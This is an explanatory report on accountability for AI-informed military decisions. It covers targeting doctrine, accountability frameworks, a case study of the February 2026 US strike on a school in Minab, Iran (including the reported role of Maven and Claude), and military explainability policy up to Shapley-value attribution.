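# Accountability for AI-informed decisions to use military force, and the limits of technical explanation

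## Decisions to use force that rely on AI, and what it means to account for them

Governments and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find and rank targets, estimate threats and suggest courses of action. A decision to use force is *AI-informed* when the people making it rely on the output of these systems. This includes both a general approving a target suggested by software and a cabinet weighing a computer-generated warning of attack. If the resulting force kills the wrong people, or starts a war without lawful grounds, the public and the victims will want to know who must answer for it. A common proposal is that military AI should come with explanations of its outputs. How much those explanations would help depends on the kind of decision, what the machine contributed to it, and what answering for a decision involves.

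### Two decisions and two roles

*Resort to force* is a state's decision to begin using armed force. Heads of government usually make this decision, and the United Nations Charter is the main law that governs it. *Targeting* happens during a war, when commanders choose whom and what to attack under international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). Most writing on military AI concerns targeting. In *Computer says, “war”*, their introduction to a collection of studies on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that scholars and officials have neglected resort to force.

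AI can be used in either decision in two ways. A *decision-support system* gives predictions or recommendations to a person who keeps the formal power to decide. An autonomous system acts without waiting for a person to decide. For example, an *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

The Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the American company Palantir, supports targeting decisions. Hudson (2026) explains in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a critical commentary, that it analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to pick out potential targets. American forces relied on it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets struck at more than 1,000 in the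 first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, and 13,000 after a month.

Autonomous action in targeting does not require AI. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out that some classifications of autonomous weapons include landmines. A more modern example would be a drone that still finds and hits a vehicle matching its stored target profile after jamming has cut the link to its pilot.

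AI that supports decisions to resort to force could take the form of a warning model. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) describes a state that fears an attack and uses machine learning to estimate how likely its adversary's preparations are to lead to one. The state might also compare the damage it would suffer by waiting with the damage it would do by striking first when no attack was coming. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power has tested systems for anticipating military aggression.

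The remaining combination is automated self-defence. Deeks and colleagues give the example of a network defence that responds to a cyber attack by attacking the systems that launched it, faster than any official could. If the counter-attack is severe enough to count as a use of force, software has in effect made a choice that states otherwise leave to their leaders. In 2018, Deeks and colleagues knew of few defences that did more than shut the intruder out. There is much less evidence about AI in decisions to start a war than about AI in targeting. Even Erskine and Miller, who think its direct use in decisions to start a war is inevitable, describe that use as imminent rather than current.

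The machine's role affects how its errors lead to harm. Blanchard and Bruun write that when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the result can be an immediate lethal attack. A decision-support system that makes the same error does harm only if somebody acts on it. How well that extra step protects against errors depends on what the person does with the output. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, can reduce the person to a passive approver. The decision-support system is then hard to distinguish in practice from an autonomous weapon.

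### How a target reaches a strike

Many people work on a target before anyone attacks it. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a public document from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the American procedure, which can be illustrated with a fuel depot.

The depot may well be on file before the war. Each regional command keeps a database of targets related to its contingency plans and can pass a list of them to the joint force commander, who is in charge of the operation and sets the objectives and priorities. Targeting staff and intelligence analysts then build an electronic folder on the depot, covering its location, function and value to the enemy, and the points where a weapon should strike. Once the folder meets a quality standard, the depot goes on a list of candidate targets.

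At this stage the commander may, but need not, ask the intelligence agencies to vet the candidate, which means checking that its function is what the analysts believe. The doctrine reserves vetting for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, on the grounds that vetting every target would overload the agencies. The agencies' reply does not limit the commander's authority to attack.

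Legal review takes place during *validation*, when a board or similar body confirms that the depot fits the commander's guidance and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's orders on when it may use its weapons. The staff judge advocate, a military lawyer, advises the commander and staff. A separate no-strike list contains places that the law or the rules protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of states outside the conflict. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and requires a legal assessment before any engagement.

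Specialists next match a weapon to the depot, and trained staff estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property. Under American doctrine, this estimate cannot be the only basis for the decision, and the secretary of defense or the president must decide if the expected harm passes a set threshold. A component commander (the head of the air forces, for example) nominates the depot for attack in a particular period. Staff merge the nominations into one ranked list, which the joint force commander approves, amends or rejects, unless the commander has delegated that power.

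Orders then go to a unit, which plans the mission. Before the strike, the people carrying it out must positively identify the depot and check that hitting it still serves the objective. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and may recommend another attack. When a target appears at short notice, the force works through a faster sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), usually within the current day's operations.

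Blanchard and Bruun condense national versions of this cycle into four phases: setting goals, developing targets and choosing the means, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Decision support can enter at every phase, whereas autonomous weapons operate only in execution. A classification that software made early on may therefore reach the approving commander as one entry in a folder that several offices have already handled. An investigator who starts from the final approval would then have to trace the classification back through those offices.

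### Why the outputs are hard to explain

*Interpretability* is how well people can understand the internal workings that produce an output. *Explainability* is how well people can get understandable reasons for that output, by any means. A system might give its user plausible reasons while its workings remain obscure, so the user may be unable to tell whether those reasons are the true ones. Methods of explanation differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

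Older military software was easier to explain. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s and describes early ones as relying heavily on intricate decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions with fixed branches, so a patient reader can trace the path from the facts to the advice. Machine-learning developers supply many examples instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts numerical settings inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down why a certain pattern of heat, movement and phone traffic should count as a command post. Deep learning uses many layers of such settings, and Lechterman (2021) writes in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that their meaning may be virtually unknowable.

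Secrecy makes these decisions even harder to account for. Lechterman recalls the discovery in 2016 that American judges were using a biased sentencing tool whose criteria they did not understand, partly because the method was proprietary. Military systems involve classified data as well as commercial secrets. Publishing the code would not necessarily help. When Reddit published the code behind its content moderation, prominent computer scientists disagreed about how to interpret it.

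Governments face these difficulties too. States have long been unwilling to disclose why they used force. With machine learning, Deeks and colleagues observe, a state may be unable to give its reasons, because its own officials could not question the recommendation they followed. But they add that if engineers can build an algorithm that explains its recommendations, a state might account for its decision better than it does now.

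### The parts of accountability

Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct to a body that can question, judge and impose consequences. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, start from the similar idea that an agent must justify its conduct to a *forum*, which supervises, questions and judges the agent. Agent and forum can each be a person, a group or an institution. Accountability works only if both sides recognise the forum's authority, the agent is open to outside scrutiny, and the arrangement actually limits the agent's power. Someone who answers only to their own conscience may be morally responsible, but is not accountable in this sense.

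Novelli and colleagues divide the relation into seven parts. The right-hand column below applies them to an officer who approved a strike.

| Part | Question | The officer who approved a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Context | In what field? | The conduct of a war |
| Range | About what? | The approval, and the checks before it |
| Agent | Who answers? | The officer; perhaps also the state |
| Forum | To whom? | A superior, a court or a legislature |
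| Standard | By what measure? | The law of targeting and the rules of engagement |
| Process | How? | An inquiry, a hearing or a trial |
| Implications | With what consequence? | Clearance, discipline, prosecution or compensation |

What accountability involves can depend on the forum to which the account is owed. Lechterman takes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron a distinction between two senses of accountability. *Forensic accountability* looks back at an event, links people to what they did, and asks whether they deserve blame or sanction. A noisy neighbour is accountable in this sense to anyone the noise disturbs, even without a contract between them. In *agent accountability*, one party delegates a task or power to another and monitors the performance, as an employer does with an employee or, on one view of democracy, citizens do with officials.

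An institution can be accountable to those who authorise it but not to those its decisions affect. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments behind it and hardly at all to the people affected. The same could be true of an army. Its officers might report every strike to their superiors' complete satisfaction, while the family of a civilian killed in a strike has no institution to turn to. The officers and the family could then both use the word "accountable" sincerely and disagree about whether it applied.

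Forensic accountability also faces the problem of *many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can say whose contribution produced it. AI adds the people who collected and labelled the data, those who built and tested the model, and suppliers of components whose origin may be unknown. Lechterman distinguishes cases in which people merely failed to record their contributions, which better record-keeping would reduce, from chains of operations too convoluted for anyone to disentangle. Better records could probably make much of a targeting procedure traceable, since it already runs on folders, lists and orders, but they may not do the same for a deep-learning model used within it.

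Institutions also want different things from accountability. Novelli and colleagues name four goals:

- *Compliance* binds the agent to legal and ethical standards.
- *Report* ensures a proper record of the agent's conduct, so that the agent can explain and justify it and the forum can challenge it.
- *Oversight* means examining information, obtaining evidence and evaluating the conduct, before a decision as well as after it.
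- *Enforcement* settles what the agent must bear as a result.

An accountability system can pursue some of these goals without the others. An ombudsman may examine and recommend without punishing anyone, and international bodies often lack a central authority that could impose sanctions. On this view, a system that lacks one of the goals still provides a kind of accountability, though as a surrogate for the full relation. Military accountability can therefore fail for reasons other than a missing explanation. Nobody may have the power to demand the record, or nobody may face consequences after it has been read.

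### The legal standards and the place of explanation

The standard for decisions about force comes mostly from law. The UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another, except in self-defence if an armed attack occurs or when the Security Council authorises it. Customary law also requires that force used in self-defence be necessary and proportionate to its defensive purpose.

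Once a war is under way, three rules of targeting matter most. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. *Proportionality* in targeting prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* require those who plan and decide on attacks to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target.

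All of these rules call for judgment about a situation, and an account of how a model reached its output may leave that judgment out. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that the process and content of human judgment must be part of the explanation of why an outcome occurred. In its example, the police tell a prosecutor about a sighting of the suspect and a matching type of gun, but not about a video that supports the suspect's alibi, and she charges an innocent person. Even if her reasoning is flawless, it does not explain the error, because the police chose what evidence she saw. An officer who works from data that software selected is in much the same position. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that a system may correctly identify combatants whom a force may lawfully attack, yet miss morally important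 reasons to doubt that the force should do so.

Explanation most clearly helps with the reporting part of accountability, since people investigating a wrong target will want to know why the software proposed it. Lechterman, following the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, denies that transparency is sufficient for accountability in most cases, and points to documentation and a clear division of responsibilities as other ways to check a system. If an officer could print a true and readable account of why the model had put each name and building on the list, which parts of accountability would that supply, and which would still have to come from people with the authority to question the officer, a standard to judge by and the power to act on the answer?

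## The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and an American target database still listed it as part of that base. The US military investigated the strike but withheld its report. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from satellite images, human rights researchers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

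### How the school stayed on a target list

The building stopped being part of the base about ten years before the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. A *Washington Post* analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and notes an outdoor play area that appears on Google Earth from 2017. The two sites were still less than 100 yards apart, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Air Force Times reports that Reuters journalists found the school had its own website and was active on social media.

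In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the note never reached the people who develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the tool was not linked to the official target database, MIDB. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

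In the weeks before the war, planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets. Some of the intelligence on them was years old, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The software for developing targets displayed warnings that old entries needed rechecking. CNN's sources said that senior commanders, rushing to provide targets for the start of the war, bypassed those warnings for "expediency" and approved strikes that included the one on the school. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that the sources thought this decision contributed directly to the error. When The New Arab asked about the claim, the Pentagon referred it to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and did not reply.

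The base would normally have gone through several human checks. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders say it would have been a *deliberate target*, one that planners select in advance, on a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would usually have asked for computer-vision software to compare satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone did so, or whether Central Command asked for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

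The Associated Press reconstructed the morning of the strike from videos, interviews and human rights reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When the news reached Minab, school staff phoned parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. Some parents had already come and gone when several munitions struck the compound, hitting at least five buildings and collapsing the school. The Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself. There is less doubt about the weapon, as *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe, 2026) reports that journalists found evidence of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United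 States had in this war.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians in conflicts, spent months checking open sources and identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff and five parents. It estimates that 157 to 168 people died in total and another 95 to 111 were injured. The prosecutor in Minab reached a final count of 156. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks that figure down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.

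Iranian state media gave higher numbers. According to Cohen, they reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, 182 people in total, but according to the Associated Press, they reported 168 deaths in all. Reports that repeated the total may have mistaken it for the number of children. The Airwars list is the strongest evidence because it is based on people whom researchers could identify. It may still be incomplete, because researchers could not visit the site, Iran had shut down the internet, and many of the bodies were unrecognisable. The number 168 also became a political symbol, and Iran's footballers wore it on their jackets when they arrived at the World Cup.

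### What Maven does, and where Claude fits in

The Maven Smart System's three core functions are generating possible targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage after a strike, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). To generate targets, it compares classified data, probably including the DIA's databases, with open sources such as social media. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a speech that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports from the same speech that commanders using Maven can identify a target, receive a suggested unit, weapon and angle of attack, and order the strike on one screen.

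In late 2024 Palantir's system gained access to Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Klare writes that the combined system can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. According to Defense One's analysis, Claude does not recommend targets directly, but helps the other components work together and makes them easier to use. The New York Times (2026) similarly reports that Claude does not create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents.

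These descriptions may largely be compatible, since most of a list that "Maven with Claude" produced could have come from components other than Claude. Maven was combining data and assessing damage before language models existed. Claude was in use at the start of the war even though Anthropic and the Pentagon were already publicly disputing the company's refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, but a federal judge ruled the label illegal and permanently blocked it, as *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reported in August. By October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026).

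### Whether AI contributed to the error

Early reports blamed human error. Officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from an ordinary wartime mistake. Albergotti's sources went further, arguing that AI probably would not have made it. The people who compiled the target lists had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, whereas software can compare far more material. An internet search might have been enough to catch the error. Albergotti notes that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the base was known and fixed.

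In September, Bloomberg reported the findings of the Pentagon's investigators. According to ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, they attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

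In March, Palantir had been eager to link its technology to the campaign. Sankar called the campaign the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI and other technology, in an interview quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, he attributed 2,000 strikes in 48 hours to sophisticated technology combined with the skill of service members. The company could take credit for the speed and decline responsibility for its customer's data without contradicting itself. But if Palantir did not check the age of the data, and some of the staff thought its software did, part of the checking may have been no one's responsibility. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November the company was emphasising the protection of civilians in its marketing.

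The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are hard to reconcile. One describes staff who relied on getting a warning that never came, while the other describes commanders who received warnings and bypassed them. Both could be true if different people were using different software, or if the staff who prepared the targets never saw what the commanders saw. The difference affects who is to blame. An officer who overrides a warning has made a choice and can explain it. An officer who wrongly believes that the software checks for old data may have been poorly trained, in which case the people who bought the system and wrote its instructions would share the fault.

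The early and later reports differ less than their headlines suggest. People created the false label, and no public evidence shows that a model classified the school as a military building. It remains unclear whether Maven put the site forward, ranked it or matched a weapon to it. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target.

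AI might also have contributed indirectly by speeding up the campaign. Defense One argues that Maven let the military move from generating targets to selecting them faster than people could validate each step. CNN's reports of commanders in a rush are consistent with this but do not prove it, because commanders can also rush through a list compiled by hand.

If the Bloomberg report is right, this was an unusual form of automation bias, because staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound.

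### The investigation

Some Pentagon officials knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to ifeng. Cohen reports that American forces completed the first two of their usual three stages of strike assessment within a week, and that the results pointed to American responsibility. On 11 March *The New York Times* reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated DIA data. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a formal investigation followed, with interviews planned for everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

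Central Command commissioned the inquiry, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, announced it in March. A general from outside the command conducted it and submitted an initial report in April, which Central Command kept. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They also said that only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, even though commanders who were still launching strikes might have used it to avoid repeating the mistake.

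An American official defended both decisions to CNN. The official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed investigators with no connection to the agencies involved in the strike, and attributed the delay after April to failures that went back years and had several layers. The first argument has some support, since the DIA would have been examining an error in its own database. But a separate inquiry did not obviously rule out the DIA's review, which one of CNN's sources said could have run at the same time and served as evidence. The sources suspected another motive. In 2025 a DIA assessment had contradicted President Donald Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

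President Trump's account of the strike kept changing. In March he blamed Iran, then said he was unsure, then promised to accept the investigation's findings. In June, according to Crust News, he said that "mistakes are made" in war and that nobody had done it on purpose. A few weeks later he told reporters, "I don't think it was us". He also told Fox News that there might never be a conclusive report, and suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments could be AI-generated.

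Members of Congress repeatedly asked for the findings. Forty-six Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon in March, a few days before the House Democrats did. Newsday's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports that senators tried in June to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its investigation. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote again in July, arguing that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information and expected a full report.

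In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) carried the same news. By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released the report or disciplined anyone.

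In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. Crust News reports that the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and thought the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. On 22 November Iranian state media announced that the government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries (Press TV, *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries*, 2026).

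The Pentagon has acknowledged a mistaken strike much faster in the past. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US Hellfire missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul. In less than a month, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details of the operation, but it did not punish anyone. In terms of the four goals that Novelli and colleagues distinguish, the public got a report on Kabul but no enforcement, and nine months after the Minab strike it had neither for Minab.

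### The cuts to the civilian-protection office

The Pentagon had also weakened one of the offices that might have caught the error. In late 2022, Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and Hegseth later heavily cut its staff. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's work assessing harm to civilians, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped it from updating the military's no-strike lists. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

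That judgment may be too confident. Bryant also said that staff already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there, so the cuts did not create the problem. Even without the cuts, the centre might not have checked the school in Minab before February 2026. But the cuts did remove an office whose job was to look for this kind of error, independently of the people who needed targets. They also left fewer people in the Pentagon whose work would lead them to ask what had gone wrong.

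### The duty to verify a target

The duty to take precautions requires attackers to verify the target and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes from the preliminary findings that the United States breached this duty. Sarah Yager, the organisation's Washington director, said that the violation could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake". Human Rights Watch points out that American forces had built up safeguards in recent years, such as using several intelligence sources and teams that advise on the civilian surroundings. If old data still led to an attack, those safeguards had apparently failed. The organisation argues that the United States owes full reparation, and asks Congress to hold a hearing that includes the role of AI.

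Marta Bo reaches a similar conclusion in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Preliminary findings suggested that a precision strike was aimed at the school itself, and that its destruction was not a side effect of hitting the base. Bo also considers the possibility that planners fed old data into an AI platform. Such platforms let planners choose which data to use, and include functions that flag the data's age and prompt further checks. In Bo's view, failing to set those functions correctly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Whether anyone also committed a crime would depend on what they knew and intended.

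Palantir's reply bears on Bo's argument. If Maven had a function to flag old data and nobody configured it, Central Command neglected an available precaution. If Maven had no such function, Central Command still had to verify the target in some other way. The duty belongs to the attacker in both cases. A disclaimer might affect what Palantir owes its customer, but it cannot relieve the armed forces of an obligation under the law of war.

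The administration has mostly responded by denying intent, as the president did, or by doubting that the United States was responsible. Hegseth also alleged in March that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks. Human Rights Watch noted that nobody had produced evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. Denying intent answers the charge that someone deliberately bombed children, but it does not address the duty to verify, which concerns how carefully the attacker checked the target.

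A stronger defence would be that armies only have to do what is "feasible", and an officer working through more than 1,000 targets for a single day might say there was no time to recheck each one. That argument is much less persuasive for a fixed building that had been on file for over a decade, in a war whose starting date the attackers chose, than it would be for a missile launcher that appeared an hour before the strike. The check would also have taken little effort, since recent satellite images and the school's website were available to anyone. And if warnings about old data really appeared on the screen, the commanders had a specific reason to delay the strike.

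Both legal analyses date from March and rely on press reports of preliminary findings. The full file could change how a particular officer is judged, since that officer may never have seen the warnings or had access to the 2019 note. It is less likely to excuse the state, because the analyst who knew about the school, the agency that kept the database and the command that fired the missile all worked for the same armed forces, which were responsible for putting together what each of them knew.

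### What an explanation of the output would have changed

Suppose Maven did propose the building and could give a truthful, readable reason for every output. The table follows the target through the process and shows what that reason would have contained.

| Step | Likely content of a truthful explanation | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the target database | None, because people made the entry | No effect |
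| Proposal and ranking | The official database lists a naval facility here | Repeats the false label |
| Choice of weapon and estimate of civilian harm | The building is military, so few civilians are likely | Repeats the false label |
| Check of how old the data are | The entry and the image are years old | Exposes the risk, if someone acts on it |
| Comparison with new images or public maps | A wall, a play area and a school now appear here | Exposes the error |
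| Approval | The reasons already given at earlier steps | Depends on whether warnings remain visible |
| Investigation after the strike | The records and software functions that led to the target | Helps to trace the error |

At the stage where software would most likely have affected the choice, a perfect explanation could have made matters worse. "This is a naval facility in the official database" would have accurately explained the model's output. It would also have sounded authoritative to a lawyer or a commander, because such facts are supposed to come from the DIA's database. The information that could have corrected it was in the analyst's note, but Maven may never have received that note, and an explanation of how a model used its data cannot include data the model never had.

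Images might have helped more. The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If that is right, it dated from about 2019, when the separate entrances and the play area already existed. An explanation that highlighted the parts of the image behind the classification might therefore have led a careful reviewer to notice the playground. But this assumes that a model classified the image instead of copying the label from the database. A reviewer who had already read "naval facility" might also have assumed that a football pitch was for sailors to exercise on.

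A fresh check against outside sources would have been the most effective remedy. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. A message that a public map showed a primary school at the coordinates would have been hard to dismiss. The reviewer would have known from that explanation exactly what to verify, but the new evidence would have come from the decision to run the check.

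Including the source and date of the data in every explanation, as supporters of explainable AI could propose, would be an improvement, and it would have shown the age of the Minab entry to anyone who looked. If CNN's sources are right, however, the commanders already had warnings of this kind and went ahead. More detail on the screen would not have stopped them unless a rule also barred the use of old entries without a new check, and someone had the authority to enforce it against a commander in a hurry.

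Explanations usually accompany an output, but the staff who expected Maven to flag old data were relying on the absence of a warning. They needed to know in advance which checks the software performed and which they had to do themselves. A short manual and a named person responsible for the remaining checks would have helped them more than any explanation of the model's reasoning.

Explanations and logs would probably have been most useful after the strike. Investigators could use a record of what Maven received, proposed and displayed to determine whether it proposed the school as a target, whether the warnings appeared and who dismissed them. Bo suggests that better logging of decisions could help investigators in this way. The House Democrats would also get an answer to their question if the Pentagon let them read the record.

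## The requirement that military AI be explainable

The US Department of Defense, NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have all called for military AI that people can understand, but their texts differ on what people should understand about it. None of the texts clearly entitles a commander to a reason for each output, or anyone outside the armed forces to any explanation.

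### What the policies require

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) restates them. The principle closest to explainability, "Traceable", requires that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and that methods, data sources and documentation be transparent and auditable. It does not include the word "explainable". A developer could probably satisfy the principle with good records of how a model was built and tested, even if nobody could say why the model gave a particular building a high score.

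The directive goes further for weapons, requiring that their technologies and data sources be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Read literally, this means personnel must be able to explain the technology to somebody else, though the directive does not specify whom. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software like Maven, which proposes targets to people, therefore seems to fall under the traceability principle but not the stricter explainability requirement for weapons.

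Orders issued in 2026 put both texts up for revision. In January the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, published an AI strategy that puts speed first and told its chief AI office to align all existing AI policy with it. The strategy also set up a board that can waive requirements not found in statute, which may include traceability, since that is departmental policy. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It does not mention explainability; the nearest term is controllability, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the weapons directive. In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous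 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. If the department met its deadline, a new text has replaced the 2023 wording.

Congress has considered putting a related duty into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would require the Pentagon to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The House version is less specific and leaves more for the Pentagon to decide. The waiver board could not waive a duty set by statute.

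NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and its revised 2024 strategy lists the same six. Under one of them, "Explainability and Traceability", AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methods, sources and procedures. A separate principle on responsibility and accountability requires "clear human responsibility". NATO thus requires allies to provide both explanation and accountability, and does not assume that explanation will produce accountability.

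The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons recommends that states prohibit those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A commander could meet that standard by knowing reliably what a weapon will do in a given place, without knowing how its software works. The recommendation does not bind states.

Most of these texts address insiders. The measures that the United States has endorsed for all militaries likewise call for documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit (reproduced by the 315th Airlift Wing of the US Air Force). In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) distinguishes this *internal transparency* from *external transparency*, which would let other states or independent experts evaluate a system. She expects armed forces to accept internal transparency much more readily, because outside scrutiny could reveal weaknesses to an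 enemy.

### Dividing a score among its causes

Some models, such as a short formula that adds up a few readable quantities, need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. For more complex models, developers use *post-hoc* methods, which produce an explanation after the model has given its output. The most common is *feature attribution*, which estimates how much each input contributed to the output.

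Suppose a model scores buildings from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be military, and proposes every building that scores 70 or more (all numbers in this example are invented). The average score is 20. One building scores 85, and an officer wants to know why it scored 65 points above the average.

A popular method, *Shapley values*, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. The software starts with the average building, adds facts about the real building one at a time, and records how much each fact changes the score. A fact's effect can depend on which others have already been added, so the software repeats this in every possible order and averages the results. In symbols, the contribution of input *i* is the average of f(S with *i*) − f(S), where f is the model's score and S is the set of inputs added before *i*.

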